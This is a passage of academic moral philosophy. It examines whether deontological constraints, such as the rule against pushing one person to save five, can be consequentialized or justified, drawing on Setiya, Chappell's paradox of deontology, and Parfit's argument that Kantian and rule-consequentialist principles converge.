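Hurley explains how a consequentialized theory can be correct about every case without explaining anything. Suppose someone first decides which acts are permissible, then ranks their outcomes to match, and then says that people ought to bring about the top-ranked outcome. That claim will always be true, but the ranking is an "explanatory fifth wheel" because it was derived from the verdicts.

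He adds that this kind of restatement works equally well in reverse. An egoist thinks that people ought to bring about whatever is best for themselves. A deontologist can restate this as the view that people ought to perform the best act, meaning the one they have the strongest reasons to perform, and that all their reasons come from their own interests. This does not make the egoist a deontologist, just as writing Nadia's constraint as a goal does not make her a consequentialist. Hurley thinks the attractive idea that it is always permissible to do what is best can also be read as a claim about the best act. On that reading, deontologists can accept it without ranking any outcomes.

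The weight of 10 in the table has the same weakness. With any weight above 5, Nadia must not push Hugo, but with any weight below 5 she must. If the only reason to choose 10 is that she must not push him, the ranking represents the constraint accurately but can't justify it. To do that, a consequentialist needs a reason for the ranking that doesn't already assume that pushing him is wrong.

Portmore's example of his daughter shows what such a reason might look like. A father who hears of a fire at his daughter's school and can do nothing about it should still hope that she is safe. His hope comes from loving her, and doesn't depend on a prior duty to rescue her. The ranking that puts her first could therefore help explain why he should save her first if he were there. It is harder to find a similar reason for Nadia to care more about her own killings than about Oscar's. Scheffler objected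 that appealing to an agent's special responsibility for what she does only restates the constraint.

Portmore does offer a reason, in a theory he calls Kantsequentialism. Persons have a value that calls for respect, so Nadia owes Hugo respect. She therefore ought to have the goal of not treating him as a mere means, and ought to prefer outcomes in which she doesn't. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* (Emet 2010) argues that constraints do not fit into any theory that bases all reasons on the value of outcomes, and some critics think the respect owed to Hugo directly forbids killing him. Portmore rightly replies that a reason can come from Hugo's value through a ranking of outcomes. But the ranking then rests on what Nadia owes Hugo. In Kagan's terms, this puts consequentialism among the factors and something close to deontology at the foundation, while a consequentialist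 justification needs the reverse.

A consequentialist could instead argue that things go better, judged impartially, when people care much more about not killing than about preventing killings. The facts about mistakes, threats and lost trust that support a simple rule against killing would also support this goal, and might even suggest how much weight to give it. This argument would rest on consequences and would not assume that pushing Hugo is wrong. But by itself it would show only that it is good for Nadia to have the goal. The consequentialist would still have to explain why she is right to follow it on the bridge, where four more people will die because she does.

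## What a bystander should hope for

A stranger who reads about Nadia has no reason to share her special concern with avoiding killing anyone herself. In *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, Chappell (2026) imagines seeing a newspaper headline that the footbridge case has happened in real life. Someone had to choose between killing one person and letting five die, but the headline doesn't reveal which he chose. Chappell thinks a decent person, before reading on, would hope that he killed the one, as long as nothing worse followed.

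You could hope this and still think that killing him was wrong, but the combination is awkward. If it matters that people respect the constraint, you should presumably want this man to have respected it.

### Setiya's principle

The philosopher Kieran Setiya argued in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018) that if it would be wrong for you to harm one person to help several more, "you should not want others to do so either" (quoted in *The Cost of Constraints*, 2021). On his view, if Nadia must not push Hugo, a passer-by should want her not to push him. This fits the way most people would react to the transplant case. They would probably be horrified to read that a surgeon had secretly killed a healthy patient for his organs, even after learning that five other patients were now doing well.

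Setiya's principle also suggests that a consequentialist could refuse to kill. According to *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), he defines consequentialism as the view that people should do whatever has the consequences they ought to prefer, and that what they ought to prefer does not depend on who they are. If everyone ought to prefer five murders to one killing that prevents them, Nadia can leave Hugo alone and satisfy both parts of the definition. But Setiya derives this preference from the judgement that she must not push him, so it can't justify that judgement, and neither could the weight of 10 in Nadia's own ranking.

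In *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021), Cox and Hammerton argue that Setiya's theory fails to capture some features of constraints. But they find it highly plausible that, in cases like Nadia's, what an agent is required to do is linked to what others should prefer her to do. Richard Yetter Chappell also accepts this link but uses it to argue that there are no constraints.

### A new paradox

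The older puzzle, which Scheffler (1985) raised against deontologists, was why Nadia should refuse to kill when refusing leads to more killings. Chappell's *Preference and Prevention* (2022) adds the possibility that she kills Hugo but fails to save anyone.

Suppose five murderers are each about to kill a different person, and Nadia may be able to stop them all by killing Hugo. *The Cost of Constraints* compares four outcomes.

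1. Five murders: Nadia does nothing, and the murderers kill their five victims.
2. Successful rescue: Nadia kills Hugo, which saves the five.
3. Failed rescue: Nadia kills Hugo to save the five, but the murderers kill them anyway.
4. Six murders: Nadia kills Hugo for the sheer hell of it, and the murderers kill the other five.

Chappell assumes that people should prefer their permissible options to their wrong ones, and uses Setiya's principle to extend this preference to bystanders. If killing Hugo is wrong, everyone should prefer the five murders to a successful rescue that involves killing him. Consequentialists often object to this preference, but Chappell grants it for the sake of argument because anyone who believes in the constraint has already accepted it.

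Everyone should also very strongly prefer the successful rescue to the failed one. Once Nadia has killed Hugo, the only thing still undecided is whether five other people live, and there is no reason to want them to die. Chappell calls this preference "vast", meaning stronger than the preference for one fewer ordinary murder.

The failed rescue is no worse than six murders. The same six people die in both, and in the failed rescue Nadia was at least trying to save lives. Six murders are worse than five by one ordinary murder, which is a serious difference but not a vast one.

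These preferences conflict. The outcome with five murders is supposed to be the best of the four and the outcome with six murders the worst, or equal worst, and these two outcomes differ by only one murder. The two rescues rank somewhere between them, so the rescues can't differ in value by more than one murder does. Yet five people live in one rescue and die in the other.

Suppose a bystander should count each ordinary murder as 10 units of harm, so five murders count as 50 and six as 60. Each column of the table keeps all but one of the preferences.

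| Outcome | If the successful rescue beats five murders | If success hardly matters | If a failed rescue is worse than killing for fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five murders | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Successful rescue | 10 | 51 | 51 |
| Failed rescue | 60 | 60 | 101 |
| Six murders | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A deontologist who wants the successful rescue to be worse than five murders has to give it more than 50 units. If she gives it 51 and counts the five further deaths in full, the failed rescue comes to 101, which makes it 41 units worse than killing someone for fun. If she keeps the failed rescue at 60 to avoid this, saving five lives makes a difference of only 9 units, less than one murder.

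### Denying that success matters so much

Setiya defended the preference for five murders before Chappell published this argument. He thought that when five people will die unless someone wrongly kills a sixth, "the damage has been done". On his view, the successful rescue starts out as bad as five murders, and killing Hugo makes it worse. He accepted that everyone should therefore prefer even two ordinary murders to the successful rescue.

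One natural way to assign numbers is to count the successful rescue as 60, the same as six murders. The failed rescue is also worth 60, so it would make no difference whether Nadia's attempt worked. Chappell is right that this is unacceptable. The five people are still alive when she pushes Hugo, and it still matters whether they survive.

A commenter on *The Cost of Constraints* tried to give success a smaller weight for a better reason. He supposed that being a murderer is much worse than being murdered, and counted 10 units for each person who commits or attempts a murder and 1 for each death. Five murders then come to 55 units, the successful rescue to 61, and both the failed rescue and six murders to 66. Success makes a difference of 5 units, one for each life saved. That is less than the 11 units for a murder, but only because, on his count, most of the harm of a murder is that someone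 becomes a murderer.

Chappell answered that these figures make one unsuccessful attempt at murder worse than nine deaths in an accident. They also imply that Nadia should kill Hugo in a slightly different case, where killing him would stop the five from ever deciding to murder anyone, because the total would then be 11 instead of 55. The commenter agreed, and had offered the figures only to see how much of the deontologist's view they could preserve.

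Another reply, *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), argues that Setiya's conclusions sound odd only because people make false assumptions about how the badness of an outcome depends on the badness of its parts. This is a fair answer to someone who simply adds up killings. It is a weaker answer to the new paradox, which needs only the idea that some preferences are stronger than others. However we rank the four outcomes, the middle two can't be further apart than the first and last.

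A third commenter simplified the argument and then tried to use it against Chappell. Suppose Nadia kills Hugo just for fun, knowing that this will stop the five murderers but not caring. Everybody now kills for the same reason, so we don't need to compare good motives with bad ones. But if the paradox shows that it isn't wrong to kill one person to save five, it also shows that Nadia does nothing wrong. The commenter thought that killing for fun is obviously wrong, and concluded that one of the premises must be false.

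Chappell welcomed the simpler version and accepted its conclusion. He said that the killing would be permissible because there are good reasons for it, but that Nadia would be blameworthy for acting on other reasons. He compared her to a sadistic doctor who vaccinates patients because he enjoys hurting them with the needle. The doctor is a bad man, but vaccinating people is still good. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes that killing Hugo is like vaccinating a patient in the respect that matters. Patients benefit from the vaccine and have usually agreed to it, while Hugo doesn't benefit from being killed and hasn't agreed to it.

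### A duty that matters only to the agent

Deontologists can avoid the paradox more easily by rejecting Setiya's principle. Chappell reports that nearly everyone who has commented on his paper does this. They say the constraint gives Nadia a reason not to kill Hugo, but gives nobody else a reason to want her to refrain.

The agent-relative ranking from the previous section shows why this works. Nadia assigns a badness of 10 to a killing she commits and 1 to a killing by anyone else. For her, five murders have a total badness of 5, the successful rescue 10, and both the failed rescue and six murders 15. She prefers not to kill Hugo, but if she does kill him, success still matters to her as much as preventing five murders by other people. In her ranking, six murders are worse than five by 10 units instead of 1, which isn't strange, because she commits the sixth. A bystander assigns 1 to every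 killing, so he ranks the successful rescue at 1 and five murders at 5, and he hopes she kills Hugo and saves the five even though she must not kill him.

*Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) makes fun of this bystander. Ard, who believes that constraints concern only the agent, stands near a footbridge and can't stop himself shouting "Push!" When the man on the bridge tells him to do it himself, Ard replies that it would be wrong. The man says it would be just as wrong for him to push, and Ard agrees but says that this is none of his concern. Anders, who accepts Setiya's principle, would shout in horror and perhaps tackle the man to the ground. Chappell thinks both are mistaken but Anders is more principled, because Ard seems to care only about his own moral purity.

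The caricature is a little unfair. As one commenter pointed out, you can prefer the lesser of two evils without cheering for it. A bystander who is dismayed when Nadia refuses to push may be dismayed at the murderers, and wish that something else had stopped them. Chappell agreed that deontologists could say this. The same commenter described six people who each want to kill someone for fun. If the sixth succeeds, he will stop the other five. Chappell found it intuitive that an impartial bystander should prefer the sixth to succeed, but he wasn't sure how to reconcile this with his view of what deontologists should say about other cases.

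Ard faces a harder problem if he is close enough to intervene. If he hopes that Nadia will push Hugo, he seems to have no reason to stop her, but most people who think the push is wrong would expect a police officer standing beside her to stop her. Another commenter suggested that Ard could also accept a constraint against letting people die as a means. Doctors violate it if they let a patient die for his organs when they could easily save him. An officer who held back so that Hugo's death could save the five would violate it too. Ard would then have to stop Nadia, though Chappell thinks he would also have to regret being near enough to do so.

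The commenter thought this kind of regret was familiar. A bodyguard may regret having to protect his client from a minor injury when he could have prevented a much worse one to a passer-by. Chappell replied that the bodyguard has a special obligation, and that special obligations are certainly agent-relative. Chappell thereby concedes that people's duties can differ from what an outsider should hope they do. Someone reading about a fire may hope that two children he has never met survived, even though that would mean a father had left his own daughter behind. Few people would conclude that the father had no duty to save her.

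Cox and Hammerton mention another possible exception, which involves no special relationship. In a case of Joe Horton's, a rescuer can save two children from a collapsing building, but only by letting it crush her arms. She is permitted to stay outside because the sacrifice is so great. If she goes in, she can save both children as easily as one, so it would be wrong to save only one. Suppose you know that at least one child died. You should hope that the rescuer saved the other, even though saving only one was wrong and staying outside was permissible. Setiya's principle therefore doesn't hold for every duty. But neither exception explains why it should fail for Nadia, who has no special tie to Hugo and makes no sacrifice by leaving him alone.

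### Whether such a duty would be worth caring about

Some philosophers think that even Nadia should hope to act wrongly. *Preferring to Act Wrongly* (2021) discusses an article in which Nye, Plunkett and Ku call it "monstrously narcissistic" to care more about following the dictates of reason than about saving more lives. It also discusses Chris Howard's view that the reasons not to kill come from the value of particular people rather than of outcomes. If Howard is right, Nadia could have decisive reason to spare Hugo without any reason to prefer the outcome in which she spares him.

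Chappell replies that this makes the constraint trivial. A dieter can long for chocolate cake and still want, on the whole, to keep to his diet. But if it really would be better, all things considered, for him to eat the cake, then the diet isn't very important and perhaps he should give it up. Similarly, if everyone including Nadia should most want her to kill Hugo, her obligation not to kill him is like a rule of honour that nobody has any reason to care about. Chappell thinks a utilitarian could happily let deontologists keep the word "obligation" on these terms. He also replies to Howard that reasons for action could explain reasons for preference, in which case Nadia should prefer to spare Hugo because she is obliged to spare him.

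His argument is strong against a deontologist who says that Nadia herself should want to push Hugo. It is less effective against one who says only that strangers should want her to, because a duty can matter a lot to the person it protects. Ted promised to help Ed with his harvest, and a stranger who heard that Belinda would benefit by one more unit might mildly hope that Ted went to her farm instead. If he did, Ed would still have a complaint, whatever the stranger hoped. Similarly, Hugo can insist that Nadia respect his claim against her without supposing that newspaper readers hope she will.

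### Promoting other norms

Chappell calls the deontologist's position the "curse of deontology" because people who accept it should hope that others don't follow it. In one of his examples, a robot will push a man off a footbridge if a majority votes for it. One onlooker is a utilitarian and the rest are deontologists like Ard. The deontologists may not want to be complicit by voting for the push, but they hope it happens, so they should abstain and let the utilitarian decide.

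Chappell's 2026 post extends this from single acts to moral education. He argues that either consequentialism is correct or morality is regrettable, and that if morality is regrettable, well-meaning people have reason to work together against it. Until now, consequentialists have tried to show that a rule like the one protecting Hugo does enough good to be justified. Chappell instead supposes that the rule is true regardless of how much good it does, and asks whether anyone should want people to follow it.

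Chappell offers three conclusions, so that readers who reject one can still accept the next. The boldest is that true moral norms could not be predictably regrettable, which would mean that deontology is false. Nagel argued in favor of deontology when he took the value of being inviolable as some reason to believe that people are inviolable. Both philosophers infer what morality requires from what it would be good for it to require, so anyone who found Nagel's argument unconvincing should hesitate to accept Chappell's.

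The second conclusion can hold even if deontology is true. Suppose an evil demon will torture everyone unless you soon believe that grass is purple, and a pill will make you believe it. You should take the pill, although the belief will be false and unjustified. Likewise, Chappell thinks, people might be justified in training themselves and others to act on better norms than the true ones. People who don't yet know where they will be standing are safer if others are allowed to push, so each has reason to give up the right not to be pushed if everyone else does.

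A deontologist can answer that having a reason to give up a right is not the same as giving it up. If Hugo had agreed to such an arrangement, Nadia might do him no wrong by pushing him, and most deontologists could accept that. If he hadn't, whoever trained her to push him would be helping to violate his right. Chappell anticipates that deontologists may think it wrong to help corrupt people in this way, and replies that they should then at least stay out of public debate and hope that sincere consequentialists win it.

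His last conclusion is that people should promote consequentialism even if doing so is wrong, because it would do so much good that it couldn't be a very serious wrong. This will persuade only those who already think the good outweighs Hugo's claim.

The most damaging reply came from a reader who accepted much of Chappell's argument about the invented cases but doubted that it had these practical implications. In the newspaper case, it is stipulated that nothing worse followed from the killing. Real people must decide without such guarantees, and utilitarians themselves often say that violating rights rarely turns out for the best. A deontologist can therefore hope that Nadia pushes Hugo in the story and still campaign against teaching anyone to act that way. The earlier calculation about fraud supports this reply, since even a fairly reliable person was usually wrong when he favoured breaking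 the rule.

Chappell thought this was broadly right. He had been asking which norms people should follow if they could follow them successfully, and had said consequentialism would be suitable to teach young angels. But he doubted that human incompetence gave deontologists much reason to oppose beneficial public policies, such as letting people sell a kidney to someone who needs one. If they agree that a policy would do more good, they should be glad when other people support it, even if they think enacting it would be wrong. That follows on Ard's view, but opponents of kidney sales can still deny, as they often do, that the results would be good.

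A deontologist who teaches the rule against killing because of its effects holds an odd position, almost the reverse of the one that *Deontic Fictionalism* (Chappell 2023) recommends to some consequentialists. She believes the rule is true, but she wants strangers to follow it because they would do more harm without it. If they were perfectly reliable, she would still think they must not push Hugo, but she would hope that they did.

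## Parfit's argument that Kantian and consequentialist rules coincide

A deontologist and a rule-consequentialist may both teach Nadia not to push Hugo, but for different reasons. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit went further, arguing that Kantians, who base morality on what rational people could will, should accept the rules that do the most good. An older argument by the economist John Harsanyi helps explain why anyone would expect this.

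In the 1950s Harsanyi imagined people choosing moral rules behind what philosophers now call a veil of ignorance. They know how each set of rules would affect everybody, but not who they will be, so they can't favour themselves. Suppose three people must choose between a strict code and a flexible one, with these results for their well-being.

| Code | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
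| Strict | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Flexible | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Each chooser has one chance in three of being each person, so he can expect 7 units from the flexible code and 6 from the strict one. Even someone who cares only about himself will choose the flexible code. If everyone has an equal chance of being anyone, a person's expected well-being is the average, and all three will choose the code with the highest average. People choosing in this way would keep a strict rule against killing only if exceptions led to enough mistakes and threats to lower the average.

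Rawls thought that people behind the veil would be more cautious. In an example from the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, they would prefer a society with two people at 5 to one with one person at 10 and the other at 2, although the unequal society has the higher average. Rawls assumed that they would have no idea how likely they were to be each person, so they should make the worst position as good as possible. In the table, that means choosing the strict code.

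In his lectures *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) replied that assuming an equal chance of being anyone makes people just as impartial, so Rawls had no good reason to exclude it. He also described a choice about scarce medical resources in which either Green lives to 25 and a thousand other people live to 80, or Green lives to 26 and the others live to 30. Rawls's reasoning favours giving Green the extra year, even though the others would lose 50,000 years in total. Rawls agreed that his argument had unacceptable results when applied to such questions, and meant it for the basic structure of society.

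Parfit also complained that the veil makes people impartial "crudely, like frontal lobotomy", an objection that applies to Harsanyi too. Many contractualists, who base morality on what people could agree to, want to give everyone a veto against bearing great burdens for the benefit of others. The veil removes this veto, since person C agreed to the flexible code only because he didn't know he would be person C.

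### From Kant's test to the best rules

Kant's best-known test is whether someone could rationally will that everybody act as he does. Parfit gives the example of a white hotel owner during segregation who turns away black guests. The owner could happily will that every hotel owner do the same, because they already do, so he passes the test. Parfit's remedy, taken from Scanlon, is to ask what everyone could rationally will, including the guests. This gave him the first premise of an argument he developed in *On What Matters* (2011).

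1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. Everyone has sufficient impartial reason to will the principles whose acceptance would make things go best.
3. Nobody's other reasons, such as self-interest or love of family, are decisive against willing those principles.
4. There are no significantly different principles that everyone could rationally will.

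Therefore everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best, which is a form of rule-consequentialism.

Each person considers the choice separately, knowing who she is and supposing that she alone decides which principles everyone will accept, so she has nobody to bargain with or threaten. She can rationally will whatever she has sufficient reason to choose, even if she also has sufficient reason to choose something else. Things go "best" when they go as everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view, which may include a fair distribution as well as a large total.

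Parfit does not let people reject a principle on the ground that it permits wrong acts. The test is supposed to explain which acts are wrong, so relying on beliefs about wrongness when applying it would be circular. This restriction makes the consequentialist conclusion less surprising, because Hugo cannot object that killing him would be wrong and has to rely on how the principle would affect him and other people.

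### Someone whom the best rules would leave to die

The third premise is hardest to believe when applied to someone who would do very badly under the best principles. Parfit calls her Blue. If everyone accepts those principles, Blue and the people she loves will die young, but millions of other people will be saved from dying young. Parfit claims only that she could rationally choose these principles, not that she must.

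Parfit needs to assume very little altruism, because Blue is choosing for everyone who will ever live. Suppose she cares about a stranger's life only a millionth as much as her own, and the best principles would save five million strangers. Together, their lives matter to her five times as much as her own. Even if she would lose her own life and the lives of three people she loves as much as herself, she still has sufficient reason to choose the best principles.

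The fourth premise explains why Blue can't insist on a code that would save her instead. The people who would die under that code have personal reasons to reject it, and impartial reasons too, because it would make things go much worse. Blue's personal and impartial reasons conflict, so she can rationally choose either way. The others' personal and impartial reasons both favour the best principles, so they can veto her code, and their veto leads to a consequentialist result.

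The argument works less well when the difference between two codes is small. Suppose the better code would let Nadia push Hugo, and would save only a thousand more lives than the other over the whole future. If Hugo values each of these lives at a millionth of his own, together they matter to him a thousandth as much as his own, and he may have decisive reason to reject the code. Parfit thought that people always have sufficient reason to give up their lives to save two strangers. If he was right, Hugo could choose the code, but this claim is much more controversial than the claim that Hugo has reason to value a stranger's life at a millionth of his own.

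Parfit acknowledged that his premises might not separate the best principles from slightly worse ones, but he thought this unimportant. This limitation matters a good deal to the dispute over deontological claims, because the competing rules may have very similar effects. For example, two codes might differ only over secret deathbed promises.

A Kantian may also object that Hugo has not actually agreed to die. In *Responses* (2017), Parfit said that many acts are wrong, even if people could rationally consent to them, because those people do not in fact consent. He suggested a principle giving everyone rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. Such a right would protect both Hugo and the young man who refused to give the surgeon his organs. But if people have this right only because a principle granting it would do the most good, they will lose it wherever a different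 principle would do better, and if they have it for some other reason, consequences don't justify it.

### Disputes about the premises

Michael Otsuka, Jacob Ross and others published replies in 2009, while Parfit was still revising the book. In *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, Otsuka (2009) holds that people would have decisive reasons to choose principles that prohibit harming others. If he is right, they might insist on such a constraint even if a code without it would make things go better.

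Against this objection, Suikkanen (2009) points out in *Introduction* that Parfit's definition of "best" hardly limits what people may have impartial reason to want. Perhaps everyone has most reason to want principles that forbid killing one person to prevent several killings. The "best" principles would then include this constraint, but only because of a judgement about what to want that most consequentialists reject. Setiya's bystander wanted Nadia to refrain for the same sort of reason.

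Hooker (2014), in *Must Kantian Contractualism and Rule-consequentialism Converge?*, argues that Parfit seems to equate impartial reasons with agent-neutral ones. But a goal can be agent-neutral without being impartial. Everyone could have the goal that Iceland prosper, though it would favour Icelanders. Hooker also thinks the two theories are unlikely to select the same rules unless the same impartial reasons determine the choice in both. For example, if a Kantian thinks there is impartial reason to want wrongdoers to suffer and a consequentialist counts only well-being, they may well choose different rules about punishment.

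Nebel (2012), in *A Counterexample to Parfit's Rule Consequentialism*, argues against this conclusion. If Parfit has found the supreme principle of morality, it should be true in every possible world. Nebel imagines an Indifference World, where people's moral beliefs never affect what they do. In that world, accepting a rule against torture has the same results as accepting one that requires it. So either no principles are best, and torture is permissible, or all of them are equally good, and people both must and must not torture one another.

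Parfit answered in correspondence that accepting a principle might mean deciding to try to follow it, rather than just believing it. Nebel replies with a Mistakes World, in which people who try to follow a principle always end up violating it. Things would go best there if everyone tried to torture people for fun, because nobody would succeed, so Parfit's formula implies that torture is obligatory. Nebel thinks these people should *try* to torture one another but that torture would still be wrong.

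The objection is serious even though these worlds are absurd, because the principle is supposed to hold everywhere. It shows that the effects of accepting a rule may not match the merits of the acts the rule requires. Nebel suggests judging principles by the effects of following them instead. As he notes, this would bring the theory closer to act-consequentialism, and it would revive the worry that the best rule about stealing has an exception for Rosa.

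### Adding up people's claims

Parfit wanted Scanlon's contractualism to support the same rules. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong when principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. He also holds that people may object to a principle only because of its effects on single individuals, so they can't combine their complaints. Hooker (2021) explains in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics* that Scanlon would have to drop this restriction for the theories to agree, because Parfit's impartial reasons include reasons to prefer a larger total benefit.

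Parfit defended the change with another medical example. Doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or a thousand people five more years each. If the doctors compare individuals, the person who would gain twenty years has the strongest claim. Parfit thought the thousand could reasonably object that together they would lose 5,000 years.

He is surely right about the doctors. The change is more worrying for Hugo, since the five people on the track could combine their complaints against a rule that protects him. Under Scanlon's restriction, each of them would have only one life to set against Hugo's, so the five couldn't outweigh him merely because there are more of them. The restriction doesn't by itself prove that Nadia must refrain.

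In the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), Parfit took little interest in agent-relative duties. Hooker reports that Parfit thought people should minimise harm when nobody else is acting wrongly, even if this means doing some of it themselves. If someone threatens to kill many people unless we kill a few, Parfit thought we might plausibly refuse, because giving in would encourage more threats. Hugo's protection would again depend on whether the rule discourages threats.

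### Promoting the value of persons

David Cummiskey argued more directly from Kant to consequentialism, in a 1990 article and then in his book *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996). Kant thought that rational beings are ends in themselves, whose value doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Cummiskey accepts this but argues that it doesn't support Kant's constraints. If rational beings have this value, we have reason to protect their lives and their ability to reason and choose, and then to help them achieve their own aims. And if each has the same value, we have more reason to save five than one.

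Cummiskey therefore thinks that someone who sacrifices one person to save several need not treat that person as worthless or as a mere tool. Nadia could value Hugo exactly as much as each person on the track and still push him. Since rational agency comes before happiness in this theory, it would be wrong for her to kill him just to give a crowd pleasure.

Kantians usually reply that the right response to the value of persons is to respect each of them, not to preserve as many as possible. Scanlon's remark about betraying one friend to make several new ones supports this reply, because valuing something doesn't always mean wanting more of it. Cummiskey can answer that the five people on the track are also persons, and that letting them die for the sake of one needs a justification too. He shows that Kantians can't derive a constraint from the special value of persons alone. They also need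 the premise that this value calls for restraint even when restraint leads to more deaths, and consequentialists deny this premise.

If Cummiskey is right, Kant's premise supports helping people but not the constraint that protects Hugo. Hare had reached a similar view of Kant. According to the London Review of Books' review of *On What Matters*, he called himself a Kantian but thought the coherent and systematic parts of Kant were utilitarian. In *Can there be a Kantian consequentialism?* (2009), Morgan objects that Parfit's version misrepresents Kant. The objection matters to Kant scholars, but a revised principle could be true even if Kant would have rejected it.

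### Agreeing on the rules but not on the reasons

Suppose Parfit's premises are true, and everyone could rationally will the rule that forbids Rosa from taking Victor's coat. A rule-consequentialist says that taking it is wrong because the best rules forbid it, while Parfit's Kantian says it is wrong because everyone could rationally will only principles that forbid it. The good done by the rule also matters to the Kantian, but only as a reason to will the rule.

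Parfit thought this gave rule-consequentialism a stronger foundation. On that foundation, the view may avoid the charge of incoherence, because the Kantian doesn't assume that only how well things go ultimately matters. The Kantian can tell Rosa that taking the coat would break a principle everyone could will, but then the foundation is contractualist rather than consequentialist.

Hooker adds that common-sense morality should also agree with these theories, since it contains much the same duties and leaves open whether anything deeper explains them. People who look for theories that fit their convictions should not be surprised to find several. Agreement among such theories gives the rules some support, but less than it would if philosophers had developed the theories without consulting those convictions. Gideon Rosen, whom Suikkanen discusses, doubts that a principle like Parfit's can ultimately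 make acts wrong. He thinks more basic facts do, such as the fact that an act causes pain.

Even if Nadia has sufficient reason to will a strict rule for billions of people, she might not have sufficient reason to follow it on the bridge, where she is choosing a single act. In *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, Portmore (2015) argues that people don't always have sufficient reason to do what rule-consequentialism requires. If so, either the theory is false or morality sometimes demands acts that people lack sufficient reason to perform. Parfit said there were strong reasons to accept the combined theory, but he denied claiming that we ought to accept it, and said we could justifiably reject it if it conflicted too often with our intuitions.

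Hugo's case might be such a conflict. If Scheffler's Infallible Optimizer ruled out mistaken killings and pointless threats, the best principles would probably let Nadia push Hugo. Parfit's premises would then imply that Hugo could rationally will those principles, knowing that he would die. Someone who thinks Hugo has a claim against Nadia regardless of what machines can predict will conclude that the revised Kantian test does not protect that claim.
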